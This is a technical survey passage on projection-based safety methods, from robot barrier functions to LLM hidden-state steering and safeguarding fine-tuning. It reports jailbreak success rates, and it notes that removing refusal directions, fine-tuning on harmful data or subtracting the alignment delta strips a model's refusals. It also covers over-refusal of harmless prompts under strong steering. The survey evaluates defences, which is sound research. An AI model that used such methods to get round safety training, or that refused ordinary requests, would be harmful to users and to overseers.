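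Constraints can also conflict with each other. Suppose a robot in a narrow corridor is half a metre from each of two people, who are walking towards it from opposite sides at 1 metre per second. If h is the gap to each person and α(h) = h, neither gap may shrink faster than 0.5 metres per second. The constraint for the person on the left requires the robot to move right at 0.5 metres per second or more, and the constraint for the person on the right requires it to move left at least that fast. The half-spaces defined by these constraints do not intersect, so no action satisfies both. Stationary obstacles can't cause this conflict if the action is the velocity and there is no drift, because standing still satisfies every constraint.

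A backup controller avoids empty sets by building the recovery manoeuvre into the definition of safety. The backup for the braking robot is to brake as hard as possible, which takes s²/2 metres. The robot is safe if it would stop in time, so the safety margin is m = d − s²/2. This margin changes at the rate −s(1 + u), and with α(m) = m the barrier condition becomes

−s(1 + u) + m ≥ 0

At 5 metres and 3 metres per second, m is 0.5 and the condition allows any u from −1 to about −0.83. Full braking makes the first term zero, so it satisfies the condition whenever m is not negative, and the set of allowed actions cannot become empty.

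*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) applies this idea to systems whose recovery manoeuvre has no simple formula. The method uses a small region around a resting state in which a linear controller provably keeps the robot safe. A second policy, the backup, is trained to bring the robot into that region quickly. At each step, the filter simulates the backup policy and allows only actions that keep a safe recovery possible. If the actuator limits define a convex set, the allowed actions also form a convex set, and they always include the backup action.

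The learned backup policy needs no safety proof of its own, because a state counts as safe only if the policy recovers from it in simulation. A poor backup therefore makes the filter more restrictive but not less safe. A longer simulation can allow more states to count as safe, but it also adds constraints to the projection. On a lane-keeping task and a quadrotor manoeuvre with ten state variables, Yun and colleagues report 100% safety and better performance than all the methods they compared against.

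In practice they impose a condition at many moments of the simulated recovery instead of calculating a single margin, so α must be chosen more carefully. With α(h) = h, a robot 4.6 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 3 metres per second fails the condition for the moment two seconds ahead, even if it brakes fully and would stop 10 centimetres short of the wall. A function α that rises more steeply near zero removes the problem.

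The guarantee also assumes that the robot starts in a state from which the backup works, that the control rate is fast enough, and that the dynamics are known and deterministic. A gust of wind missing from the simulation could therefore invalidate the guarantee. The invariant sets that Markgraf and colleagues use can allow for disturbances of bounded size, but the whole set must be computed in advance, which becomes difficult as the number of state variables grows.

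## Projecting a language model's hidden states

A control barrier function needs a formula for the safety boundary, such as the distance from a post. Nobody has a formula for whether a text is harmful, so methods for language models learn a boundary from labelled examples, often in the model's hidden states. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer outputs a list of numbers called a hidden state, which depends on all the text so far. Editing a hidden state changes the probabilities of the next token.

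*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) introduced the Safety Polytope, a method that learns a set of safe hidden states and moves unsafe ones into it. Three claims about the method are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence: that flat boundaries classify hidden states well, that the set of safe hidden states is convex, and that moving a state into the set makes the model behave safely.

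### How the Safety Polytope works

Training starts from responses labelled safe or unsafe. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues recorded the hidden state at layer 20 for every token and gave it the label of the whole response. The harmless opening words of a harmful response therefore count as unsafe. This is defensible because a robot's safety filter also classifies a state as unsafe if it leads to an unsafe one later. But the same opening can also lead to a safe response, and no boundary can separate identical states with opposite labels.

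An encoder then turns the hidden state h into 16,384 features:

f(h) = max(0, Wh + c)

W and c are learned, and the maximum (ReLU) applies to each feature separately. A training penalty keeps most features at zero, with the aim that each will represent a single recognisable concept.

The polytope is an intersection of half-spaces in these features, and each half-space contributes one flat face, or facet. The violation of facet k is

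vₖ(h) = aₖ·f(h) − bₖ

and a state counts as safe if no violation is positive. During training, a safe state incurs a loss unless it is inside every facet by a set margin. An unsafe state incurs a loss unless it is outside one particular facet by the same margin. That facet is usually the one it violates most, with some random reassignment so that a few facets don't do all the work.

At run time, the method checks the hidden state before each new token. If the state violates a facet, the method looks for a nearby state h′ that

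minimises Σ|h′ᵢ − hᵢ| subject to vₖ(h′) ≤ 0 for every facet k

The model then runs its remaining layers on h′ and produces the next token.

### From whole trajectories to single states

Chen and colleagues motivate the polytope with a theorem from Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. The theorem describes each policy by its expected discounted feature totals over a run and assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of those features. If several policies are safe, any policy whose expected totals are a weighted average of theirs is also safe. This is the same convexity that occupancy measures have, with features in place of visits.

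The theorem doesn't apply to single hidden states, because averaging them has a different meaning. Averaging two policies' expected totals or occupancies is equivalent to choosing between the policies by coin toss. Suppose a patient can safely take drug A or drug B but not both, and one safe response recommends A while another recommends B. A coin toss gives the patient one of these two safe responses. Averaging their hidden states produces a third hidden state, from which the model might recommend both drugs.

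The assumption of linear costs is also much stronger for language. In a finite problem it loses no generality, because Lindner and colleagues can use the occupancy of every state-action pair as a feature. In a language model the state is the whole text so far, and a hidden state compresses that text into a few thousand numbers. Whether harm is linear in features of those numbers is an empirical question. Chen and colleagues appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions.

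The theorem's safe set is built from policies already known to be safe, so it lies inside the true safe set. The Safety Polytope relies on a trained classifier, which can err on either side of the true boundary. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not apply to it, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

### The encoder can make the safe set non-convex

The polytope is convex in the encoder's features, but the method edits the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state is a single number h, with features max(0, h) and max(0, −h). A facet with both weights equal to −1 and b = −1 requires

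−max(0, h) − max(0, −h) ≤ −1

which is the same as |h| ≥ 1. The states 1 and −1 are safe, but their midpoint, 0, is not. This is the post from the robot example in one dimension, and the projection jumps at 0.

In feature coordinates, the two safe states are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), satisfies the facet's constraint, but no hidden state has those features because h cannot be both positive and negative.

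The safe set is convex in h if none of the facet weights is negative. Each violation is then a sum of convex functions minus a constant, and the states where a convex function is at most zero form a convex set. If some weights are negative, the set may or may not be convex. With weights 1 and −1 in the example, the two features combine to give h itself, so the facet is a half-space, which is convex.

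Chen and colleagues do not restrict the signs of the weights. A restriction would make the classifier less flexible, because no feature could then count in a response's favour.

### An approximate search instead of a projection

Even with a convex safe set, the steering step would lack the properties of Euclidean projection. It measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates, and under that distance a convex set can have many nearest points. For example, if two coordinates must add up to at most 1, then (1, 0), (0, 1) and every point on the line between them are all nearest points to (2, 1).

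The published method also doesn't solve this problem exactly. It takes 100 gradient steps on

Σ|h′ᵢ − hᵢ| + λ₁ Σₖ max(0, vₖ) + λ₂ Σₖ min(0, vₖ)

where the second term penalises violations and the third rewards moving deeper inside the facets. A fixed number of steps doesn't guarantee that the state reaches the polytope. If λ₂ is positive, the search also has no reason to stop at the boundary.

Chen and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ separately for each model. For Qwen2-1.5B they used λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 5,000. With these weights, optimizing the objective is very different from finding the nearest safe state, because moving one unit deeper inside one facet outweighs several hundred units of violation at another.

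### Results against attacks

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three fairly small models, Llama2-7B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2-1.5B, with nine ways of eliciting harmful responses. These included plain harmful requests, jailbreak prompts written by people, and several algorithms that search for a string that makes the model comply. The strongest was Adaptive Attack. For each model, they trained the polytope on 80% of the attack strings from the three most effective methods other than Adaptive Attack. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, with the other eight methods averaged.

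| Model | Eight methods, before | Eight methods, after | Adaptive Attack, before | Adaptive Attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 7.0 | 0.05 | 60 | 2 |
| Ministral-8B | 50.2 | 1.7 | 100 | 14 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 18.5 | 0.8 | 100 | 100 |

Attack success on Qwen2-1.5B, averaged over all nine methods, fell from 27.6% to 11.8%, but the polytope stopped nearly all of the weaker attacks and none of the strongest. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.1 points on any model.

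Chen and colleagues report that steering can produce incoherent text under many attacks, especially on Ministral-8B. An incoherent response counts as a failed attack, so part of that model's improvement may come from breaking its output rather than making it safe.

They also ran the method without the encoder on seven of the nine attack methods. In that version, the safe set is a polytope in the space of hidden states and is therefore convex.

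| Model | No defence | Polytope without encoder | Polytope with encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 7.8 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 47.9 | 51.5 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 14.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The convex version worked very well on Qwen2-1.5B, helped a little on Llama2-7B and did not help on Ministral-8B. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety patterns are easier to capture directly in Qwen2's smaller hidden state, which has 1,536 numbers instead of 4,096. The method's success on the other two models depends on an encoder that removes the guarantee of convexity.

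### Flat boundaries classify well

The evidence for classification is stronger. On BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled questions and answers in 14 harm categories, the polytope classified 80% to 82% of examples correctly, depending on the model. An ordinary neural network of similar size classified 83% to 84% correctly. A single facet reached 80% to 81%, although it did little better than chance on misinformation.

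Adding facets lowered attack success until there were about 20 on Llama2-7B and about 30 on the other two models, and it improved classification accuracy until there were about 30. Many facets were rarely active during training, so the useful number may be smaller.

A July 2026 follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026), trained a separate classifier for each harm category and replaced the encoder with a sparse autoencoder, which also has to reconstruct the hidden state from its features. On Qwen3.5-9B, the paper reports that two planes were optimal for 12 of the 14 categories. One of the others needed three, and the last had no completed run. Accuracy ranged from 95% to 99%.

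Two planes are enough for high accuracy on this model, but the result doesn't show that two is optimal, since one might do as well. Uehara and colleagues chose the number of planes by grouping the unsafe examples into clusters and scoring how well separated the clusters were. That score is undefined for a single cluster, so the procedure could not choose fewer than two. The researchers did not run a full sweep of other numbers on this model.

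These tests also used held-out examples from the same dataset, and Uehara and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade the classifier. On a separate benchmark of 482 prompts, they compared Qwen2-1.5B with and without a polytope that blocks flagged responses. The polytope raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1% but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%. The model already refused most harmful prompts by itself, so the classifier mostly added false alarms.

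### Cone-shaped unsafe regions

Uehara and colleagues also replaced each plane with a cone. A cone has a tip t, an axis u of length 1 and an opening angle α, and a feature vector z counts as unsafe if

(z − t)·u > |z − t| cos α

This means the direction from the tip to z is within α of the axis. At α = 90° the right-hand side is zero and the cone becomes a half-space. At smaller angles the unsafe region is narrower, which suits harmful examples that point in similar directions.

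The safe set is everything outside the cones, and it is not convex if a cone is narrower than 90°. Take a cone in the plane with its tip at (0, 0), its axis pointing up and an angle of 45°. The points (−2, 1) and (2, 1) are safe, but their midpoint (0, 1) is on the axis, inside the cone. Euclidean projection sends (0.01, 1) to about (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.01, 1) to about (−0.5, 0.5). Every point on the axis above the tip has more than one nearest safe point, while the disc around the post had only one such point. The jump between projections on either side of the axis grows with distance from the tip. This would matter for steering, but it doesn't matter for a classifier, which never moves the point.

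The size of the cones' advantage is less certain than the headline result suggests. In a single classifier trained on all categories, cones reached 95.6% accuracy and the polytope 94.0%. However, the cones' axes had equal length while the polytope's weights varied in scale, and Uehara and colleagues blame this variation for the polytope's lower accuracy. They also tried cylinders with axes of equal length. Most of the cylinders collapsed to a radius of zero during training, leaving pairs of parallel planes, and this classifier reached 95.0%. So scaling, not shape, probably explains most of the gap between the polytope and the cones.

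The separate classifiers for each category support this reading. On Qwen3.5-9B with the sparse autoencoder, cones were more accurate in five categories, the polytope was more accurate in five, and two were tied. The largest difference was on child abuse, where the cone was more accurate by 1.7 percentage points.

### What refusal directions add

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in hidden-state space controls whether a model refuses a request. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) instead reports cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction affects refusal. Adding such a direction to the hidden states makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones.

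Later work also finds more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 types of refusal and finds that their directions typically differ by about 53 to 66 degrees. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) extracts 22 successive refusal directions, and some harm categories require removing more of them than others. According to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), refusal of harmless requests spans more dimensions than refusal of harmful ones, so an edit along a few directions may miss it.

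These findings are evidence against a single flat boundary, but they are consistent with a polytope, which can have a facet for each direction. They do not show that the set of safe states is convex. Wollschläger and colleagues found convex cones, but these contain directions for editing a state, not safe states. A direct test would average the hidden states of two safe responses, let the model continue from the average, and judge whether the resulting text is safe. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Uehara and colleagues report such a test.

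The directions can also affect each other through later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction weakened an orthogonal one in later layers, although they also found some directions that barely affect each other. A state that satisfies every facet at layer 20 may therefore still lead to unexpected changes later.

### From a safe state to safe behaviour

Removing a refusal direction is an exact projection. If r is a refusal direction of length 1, the edit replaces the hidden state h with h − (r·h)r, the nearest state with no component along r. These states form a flat, convex set, so the projection has all the good properties described earlier. But it makes the model answer harmful requests, because whether a projection improves behaviour depends on how the rest of the network responds to states in the set.

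Chen and colleagues' comparison with an ordinary network classifier shows that classification accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a classifier steers. They trained the network to classify the same hidden states, then used it in the same steering procedure. The table gives the classification accuracy and the attack success after steering, averaged over all nine methods.

| Model | Accuracy, polytope | Accuracy, network | Attack success, polytope | Attack success, network |
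|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.2 | 97.3 | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 90.8 | 92.9 | 3.0 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0 | 87.6 | 11.8 | 16.4 |

The network classified better than the polytope on every model but was a worse guide for steering. Chen and colleagues attribute the polytope's advantage in steering to its geometry. But the comparison doesn't show that convexity made the difference, because the two classifiers also differed in training loss, and the polytope with its encoder is a neural network whose safe set may not be convex.

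Another test used the polytope only as a detector and replaced the next token with "Sorry" whenever a state was flagged. This cut attack success on Ministral-8B to 0.2%, lower than with steering, but MMLU accuracy fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to guessing. The detector must have flagged many harmless questions. Steering with the same polytope kept accuracy at 63.3%, so it presumably edited many of those states without changing the answers. Crossing the learned boundary evidently can have little effect on what the model does.

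Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, re-tested the Safety Polytope on 80 harmful behaviours absent from training and got much weaker results. The polytope reduced average attack success from 51.2% to 23.9% on Ministral-8B and from 23.9% to 5.4% on Qwen2-1.5B, but raised it slightly on Llama2-7B, from 6.1% to 6.9%. Against Adaptive Attack, the polytope changed attack success by at most four percentage points on each of four models. Tran and colleagues were promoting a competing method and did not use Chen and colleagues' separate steering settings for each model. But changing the main setting on a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B, made almost no difference, so the unfamiliar behaviours are the more likely explanation for the weaker results.

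BarrierSteer learns curved boundaries with several small networks and treats them as control barrier functions. It combines these into one function, so each correction is a projection onto a half-space. A correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 191 for the polytope's 100 gradient steps. On the same held-out behaviours, BarrierSteer reduced average attack success to 1.3% or less on all four models.

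Tran and colleagues also tested flat boundaries directly in the hidden states of Qwen2-1.5B, using one for each of 14 risk categories and combining them into a convex safe set. These boundaries reduced harmful responses from 22.8% to 2.9%, while curved boundaries reduced them to 0.9%. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' good result for this model without an encoder, and suggests that a convex set can provide most of the benefit on at least one model.

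However, that test used a high steering strength, which can reduce harmful responses by making the model refuse almost anything. The next table shows how BarrierSteer's strength setting α affects Qwen2-1.5B in the main experiment. The fourth column is the percentage of XSTest prompts that the model refused. XSTest is a test of whether models refuse harmless requests.

| Strength α | Average attack success | Adaptive Attack success | Refusals on XSTest | MMLU accuracy |
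|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.9 | 62.0 | 27.6 | 55.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 |

At α = 0.01 the model kept its knowledge and refused few additional harmless requests, but a quarter of the adaptive attacks still succeeded. Stronger settings blocked more of those attacks but made the model much less useful.

Under a simplified model of how hidden states change, BarrierSteer's theorem guarantees that each correction to a state outside the learned safe set shrinks the violation to at most e^−α times its previous size. At α = 0.01 that is a reduction of about 1% per token, so halving the violation could take 69 tokens. The measured fall in attack success is far larger than this rate would suggest. One possible reason is that the correction also cancels any movement towards the unsafe side since the previous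 token. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies to hidden states, depends on the learned boundary being right, and gives no strict worst-case protection for the text the model writes.

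## Projecting a language model's weight updates

Steering a hidden state must be repeated for every token. The alternative is to correct the model's weights once, usually when a developer fine-tunes a finished model by training it further on new data. Fine-tuning can undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 3% to 96%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, raised it to 87%. Projection methods try to keep what the model learned from the new data and discard the part of the weight change that damaged its safety.

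### Three uses of a safety direction

Most of these methods work with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains an update ΔW, the product of two much thinner matrices. Safe LoRA compares the aligned model, which developers have trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, with the base model it came from. For each layer, V is the aligned weight matrix minus the base one. Hsu and colleagues assume that the columns of V span the safe directions, and replace ΔW with ĈΔW, where

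Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The method projects the update only in layers where ΔW and ĈΔW point in sufficiently different directions, because projecting more layers removes more of what the model has learned.

Suppose a layer has two weights, alignment moved them in the direction v = (0.8, 0.6), and fine-tuning then changed them by (1, 2). The projection onto v is (1.6, 1.2), and the discarded part is (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity between the update and its projection is 0.89, so Safe LoRA would project this layer if its threshold were 0.9 and leave it unchanged if the threshold were 0.5.

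*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) does almost the reverse. It runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the model and finds the main directions U of each layer's output. A fixed matrix, I − UUᵀ, then stops the adapter from changing the layer's output along those directions. If U were the v of the example, SaLoRA would keep (−0.6, 0.8), the part that Safe LoRA discards. The two methods derive their directions from different data, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they rest on different assumptions about where to look for safety. SaLoRA also protects each layer separately, so changes in earlier layers still alter the input to later ones.

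*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty instead of a hard projection. It adds λ|(I − C)ΔW|² to the training loss, where C projects the weight update ΔW onto the alignment direction. If the task loss were half the squared distance from (1, 2) and the alignment direction were (0.8, 0.6), a λ of 1 would cut the part of the update perpendicular to that direction to a third, giving roughly (1.4, 1.47).

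The updates that a hard projection allows form a linear subspace, so every update has a unique closest allowed update. This does not guarantee that the resulting models are safe.

### What the formulas allow

A subspace that contains V also contains −V. Adding −V to the aligned model turns it back into the base model. The exact projection leaves this update unchanged and AsFT's penalty on it is zero, so the constraint allows the most obvious way to remove alignment. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) reports harmfulness scores for Llama-2-7B's responses, on a scale from 1 to 5, of 1.74 for the aligned model and 4.27 for the base model. A half-space that allowed movement along V but not against it would at least exclude this update.

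The exact formula also gives no useful projection when V is square. If V is invertible, Ĉ is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. If V's columns are linearly dependent, the inverse does not exist. Hsu and colleagues adapted only square matrices in Llama-2-7B, yet they report that the exact version made the fine-tuned model much safer. The formula can't account for this result, which might come from rounding error in a nearly singular inverse.

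The default version avoids the inverse by using C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Doubling V doubles the output, so this is not a projection. In the two-weight example, if V is 0.1 times v, the result is (0.16, 0.12) instead of the projection's (1.6, 1.2). A small V therefore shrinks the whole update, which keeps the model close to the aligned one whatever the update's direction.

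### How well the methods work

Hsu and colleagues projected every layer of the model trained on the 100 harmful examples. Its harmfulness score returned to 1.055, against 1.058 for the original model, and its general quality score returned to 6.34, against 6.31. Discarding the update would have given nearly the same scores, so this result is little evidence of whether the method can separate harmful learning from useful learning.

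They also tested mixed data, fine-tuning the model on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples and then projecting seven layers, about 11% of the total. The share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse fell from 45% to 9%, while its summary score fell only from 50.7 to 49.8, still far above the original model's 34. For Llama-3-8B, which needed projection in about 35% of its layers, the share of unrefused requests fell from 21% to 10%.

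Later comparisons have been less favorable to Safe LoRA. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two smaller models on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. The table shows each model's instruction-following accuracy and the percentage of harmful requests it failed to refuse.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B, unrefused | Gemma-3-4B, accuracy | Gemma-3-4B, unrefused |
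|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.6 | 2.7 | 76.5 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 83.0 | 60.6 | 84.4 | 48.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9 | 62.1 | 85.1 | 4.0 |
| SaLoRA | 81.6 | 40.6 | 85.0 | 54.6 |
| CSULoRA | 79.2 | 1.7 | 85.8 | 1.4 |

Safe LoRA worked very well on Gemma and not at all on Llama. CSULoRA, the researchers' own method, keeps the part of the update inside an alignment subspace and shrinks the rest instead of deleting it. It shrinks a part more if that part is large compared with the aligned part. In a one-sided version of the two-weight example, CSULoRA would keep 81% of the off-direction part, giving (1.11, 1.85). If the entire update were off-direction, it would keep about 5%.

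Marchenko Breneur and colleagues conclude that soft shrinking is more reliable than hard projection in the settings they tested. The evidence is fairly thin, since they used one random seed, counted any response without a recognised refusal phrase as a successful attack, and gave SaLoRA only 64 safety samples. They describe their subspace as a proxy that may be noisy or entangled with other learning, and claim no formal guarantee.

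In tests by its developers, AsFT also beat Safe LoRA. Across four tasks on Llama-2-7B, with 10% harmful data, the average rate of harmful output was 6.9% for AsFT, 14.5% for Safe LoRA and 35.5% with no defence. AsFT also had the highest average accuracy. But the cosine similarity between harmful updates and the alignment direction was only about 0.0006. If C projects onto that single direction, almost the whole update lies outside it, so AsFT's penalty is nearly the same as a penalty on the size of the update. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that penalising the part along the alignment direction instead did not reduce harm, as one would expect when that part is so small.

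The obvious control is to shrink the whole adapter by a constant factor, without using a safety direction. The main comparisons for Safe LoRA, AsFT and CSULoRA all omit it.

### Testing for a safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues included a similar control. They studied five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with one to seven billion weights. For each model, they took the difference between the aligned and base weights and used a singular value decomposition to find the main directions of change. They repeated the analysis with models they had trained specifically on safe responses.

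They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful responses. A "parallel" projection kept only the part of an update along the top alignment directions, and an "orthogonal" projection removed that part. They varied the share of directions used from 1% to 99%, and repeated the experiments with random directions. The next table shows results for parallel projection with half of the directions kept. The accuracy figures are for the models trained on maths, and the harmfulness scores, which range from 1 to 5, are for those trained on harmful responses.

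| Model | Maths accuracy, alignment directions | Maths accuracy, random directions | Harmfulness, alignment directions | Harmfulness, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 25% | 22% | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 55% | 53% | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 65% | 64% | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 76% | 75% | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Llama-2 7B | 26% | 25% | 2.61 | 2.15 |

On every model, projecting onto the alignment directions preserved more of the maths gain than projecting onto random directions, but also more of the added harm. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that any weight change in the alignment directions has a large effect. The result counts against Safe LoRA's premise. On Llama-2, full fine-tuning raised maths accuracy from 20% to 30% and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.41. Random directions kept half of the maths gain and only a quarter of the added harm, while the alignment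 directions kept about half of each.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on maths data with 20% harmful examples mixed in, then applied the orthogonal projection. Removing the alignment directions reduced maths accuracy faster than removing random ones, and harmfulness fell at a similar rate either way. They then measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped, and found that harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with useful fine-tuning than with alignment. If safety had its own subspace, harmful fine-tuning and alignment should overlap strongly, since they push safety in opposite directions.

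These experiments don't exactly reproduce Safe LoRA, which projects only selected layers. But Ponkshe and colleagues also examined layers individually and found none that separated safety from general learning. Their claim that safety is not linearly separable goes somewhat beyond their evidence, which covers only subspaces from particular weight differences. Still, their results are strong evidence against the subspace that Safe LoRA uses.

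CSULoRA removed nearly all of the harm on Llama while keeping 60% of the gain in accuracy. One possible explanation is that refusal fails suddenly once the weights have moved far enough, while skill at a task changes gradually. If so, any shrinking of the update that brought the model back across that threshold would seem to remove harm selectively. Llama-2's results with random directions fit this explanation, though the other models' results are less clear.

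Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, are more optimistic about separating safety from useful learning. They found that models' losses on individual examples before and after fine-tuning had a correlation between 0.77 and 0.995 for harmful examples, but at most 0.55 for ordinary ones. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the safety mechanisms largely intact. However, correlation ignores the overall level of the loss, so it would be perfect even if fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful example by the same amount, making the model more likely to produce all of them.

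Their repair method is more persuasive than this argument. It changes the weights by H⁻¹g, where g is the direction that most increases the loss on harmful text and H measures how sharply the loss on useful text curves. This has the same form as the correction L⁻¹a in PCPO, with a distance that penalises disturbing useful behaviour. After fine-tuning on a benign dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 3.0% of test prompts with this method, 8.1% with SaLoRA and 11.0% with Safe LoRA. Choosing a good distance may therefore matter more than finding a subspace reserved for safety.

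### Safety basins

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a sudden loss of refusal when they moved models' weights in random directions. They tested four chat models with seven or eight billion weights: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. They scaled each random direction layer by layer, so a step of 0.1 changed every layer by 10% of its size. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful prompts and searched its responses for refusal phrases.

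The models stayed as safe as before when their weights were close to the original ones, but further out, refusals collapsed in what looked like a single step. Peng and colleagues called the region where safety held steady a safety basin. Scores on ordinary knowledge tests instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually with distance.

If an attack counts as successful whenever the output contains no refusal phrase, then nonsense counts as a success, and the edge of the basin could be the point at which the model stops working. Peng and colleagues report that the models still wrote fluently where attack success was high. But Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that the safety basins of newer Llama and Qwen models were about as large as the regions in which the models kept their basic language ability. A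 Mistral model had a much smaller safety basin, so that model, at least, became unsafe before it lost its basic language ability.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that larger models had wider basins, and that a Qwen model with half a billion weights had a smooth slope instead of a basin. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that safety is unchanged in more than 90% of random directions when the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. They also used gradients to search for the worst direction, and along it the models lost all their measured abilities at the smallest step plotted.

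Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version looked much like a random one. Training on Alpaca produced a narrower basin, and ten steps of training on harmful data led to a rapid loss of safety but left other abilities intact. Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured a similar asymmetry in three models, which tolerated between 13 and 67 times as much movement along the alignment direction as along a harmful one.

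A wide basin does give a mathematical guarantee, but a very weak one. It applies to a smoothed model, which adds fresh random noise to its weights before answering. If the smoothed model's average safety score is p and the noise has standard deviation σ, then after any weight change of total length r the score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen, Wei and colleagues established a p of at least 0.9 with σ = 0.003. The guaranteed score stays above 0.5 only while r is below about 0.0038. The noise itself moves a model with seven billion weights by a total of about 250, some 65,000 times as far. The weight changes within 0.0038 of the original do form a convex set, a ball, but almost any useful fine-tuning would leave it.

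### What random slices can miss

Plots of safety basins can't establish that the safe set is convex, even though they look convex. A one-dimensional plot can show only that the safe set meets one line through the original model in a single unbroken piece. A set can meet every line through the model this way and still not be convex. One example is the set of points (x, y) with √|x| + √|y| ≤ 1. Every line through (0, 0) meets this set in one piece. The set contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint (0.5, 0.5), where the square roots add up to about 1.41.

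A two-dimensional plot also tests lines that miss the centre, but only within one plane. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random plane almost never comes near a particular dangerous direction. Suppose a model is unsafe only when its weights have moved between 0.01 and 0.02 along one such direction. The safe set then has a gap, so it is not convex. But a random step of length 1 in seven billion dimensions typically moves the weights only about 0.00001 along that direction, so random slices would show only safe models.

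Peng and colleagues noted a related limitation, which is that random directions are nearly orthogonal to the path of fine-tuning, so they plotted the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one. Statistical confidence that most directions are safe doesn't solve the problem either, because training on harmful data moves the weights in one of the unsafe directions.

A slice can, however, disprove convexity. When Peng and colleagues removed Vicuna's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, attack success along the line they tested had a local maximum at the original weights. Models slightly to either side refused more often. If the safety limit is just below the original model's attack success rate, the models on either side meet it but the original, which lies between them, does not, so the safe set is not convex. With only 80 prompts, a small difference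 could be noise, but the result is a reason not to assume that the safe set is convex, even close to a trained model.

### Merging as a midpoint test

Developers often merge models by averaging their weights. An equal merge is the midpoint of its parents, so if both parents are safe, checking whether the merge is also safe tests whether the set of safe weights is convex. Many published merges have at least one unsafe parent, so they can't be used for this test.

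| Models combined | Both safe? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 base and chat models | No | Safety held near the chat model and was much worse at the base model |
| Llama-2 chat and a version fine-tuned on harmful data | No | The path left the safety basin |
| Llama-2 chat and a version fine-tuned on harmful and safe data | Yes | The fine-tuned model stayed in the basin |

All three cases come from Peng and colleagues. The first two show how far a safe model can move towards an unsafe one, but they do not test convexity. The third is consistent with a convex safe region, at least between a model and its close descendant.

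Merges that repair a damaged model also start with an unsafe parent. RESTA adds a "safety vector" to the fine-tuned weights. In the comparison by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, it reduced the share of requests that Llama did not refuse from 60.6% to 5.2%, but accuracy fell to 66.5%, below that of the original model. SafeMERGE uses Safe LoRA's selection rule but replaces projection with merging. It blends a fine-tuned layer with its aligned counterpart only if the fine-tuned layer is too far from the alignment subspace. Success with either method shows that moving towards a safe model can help, even if the safe set is not convex.

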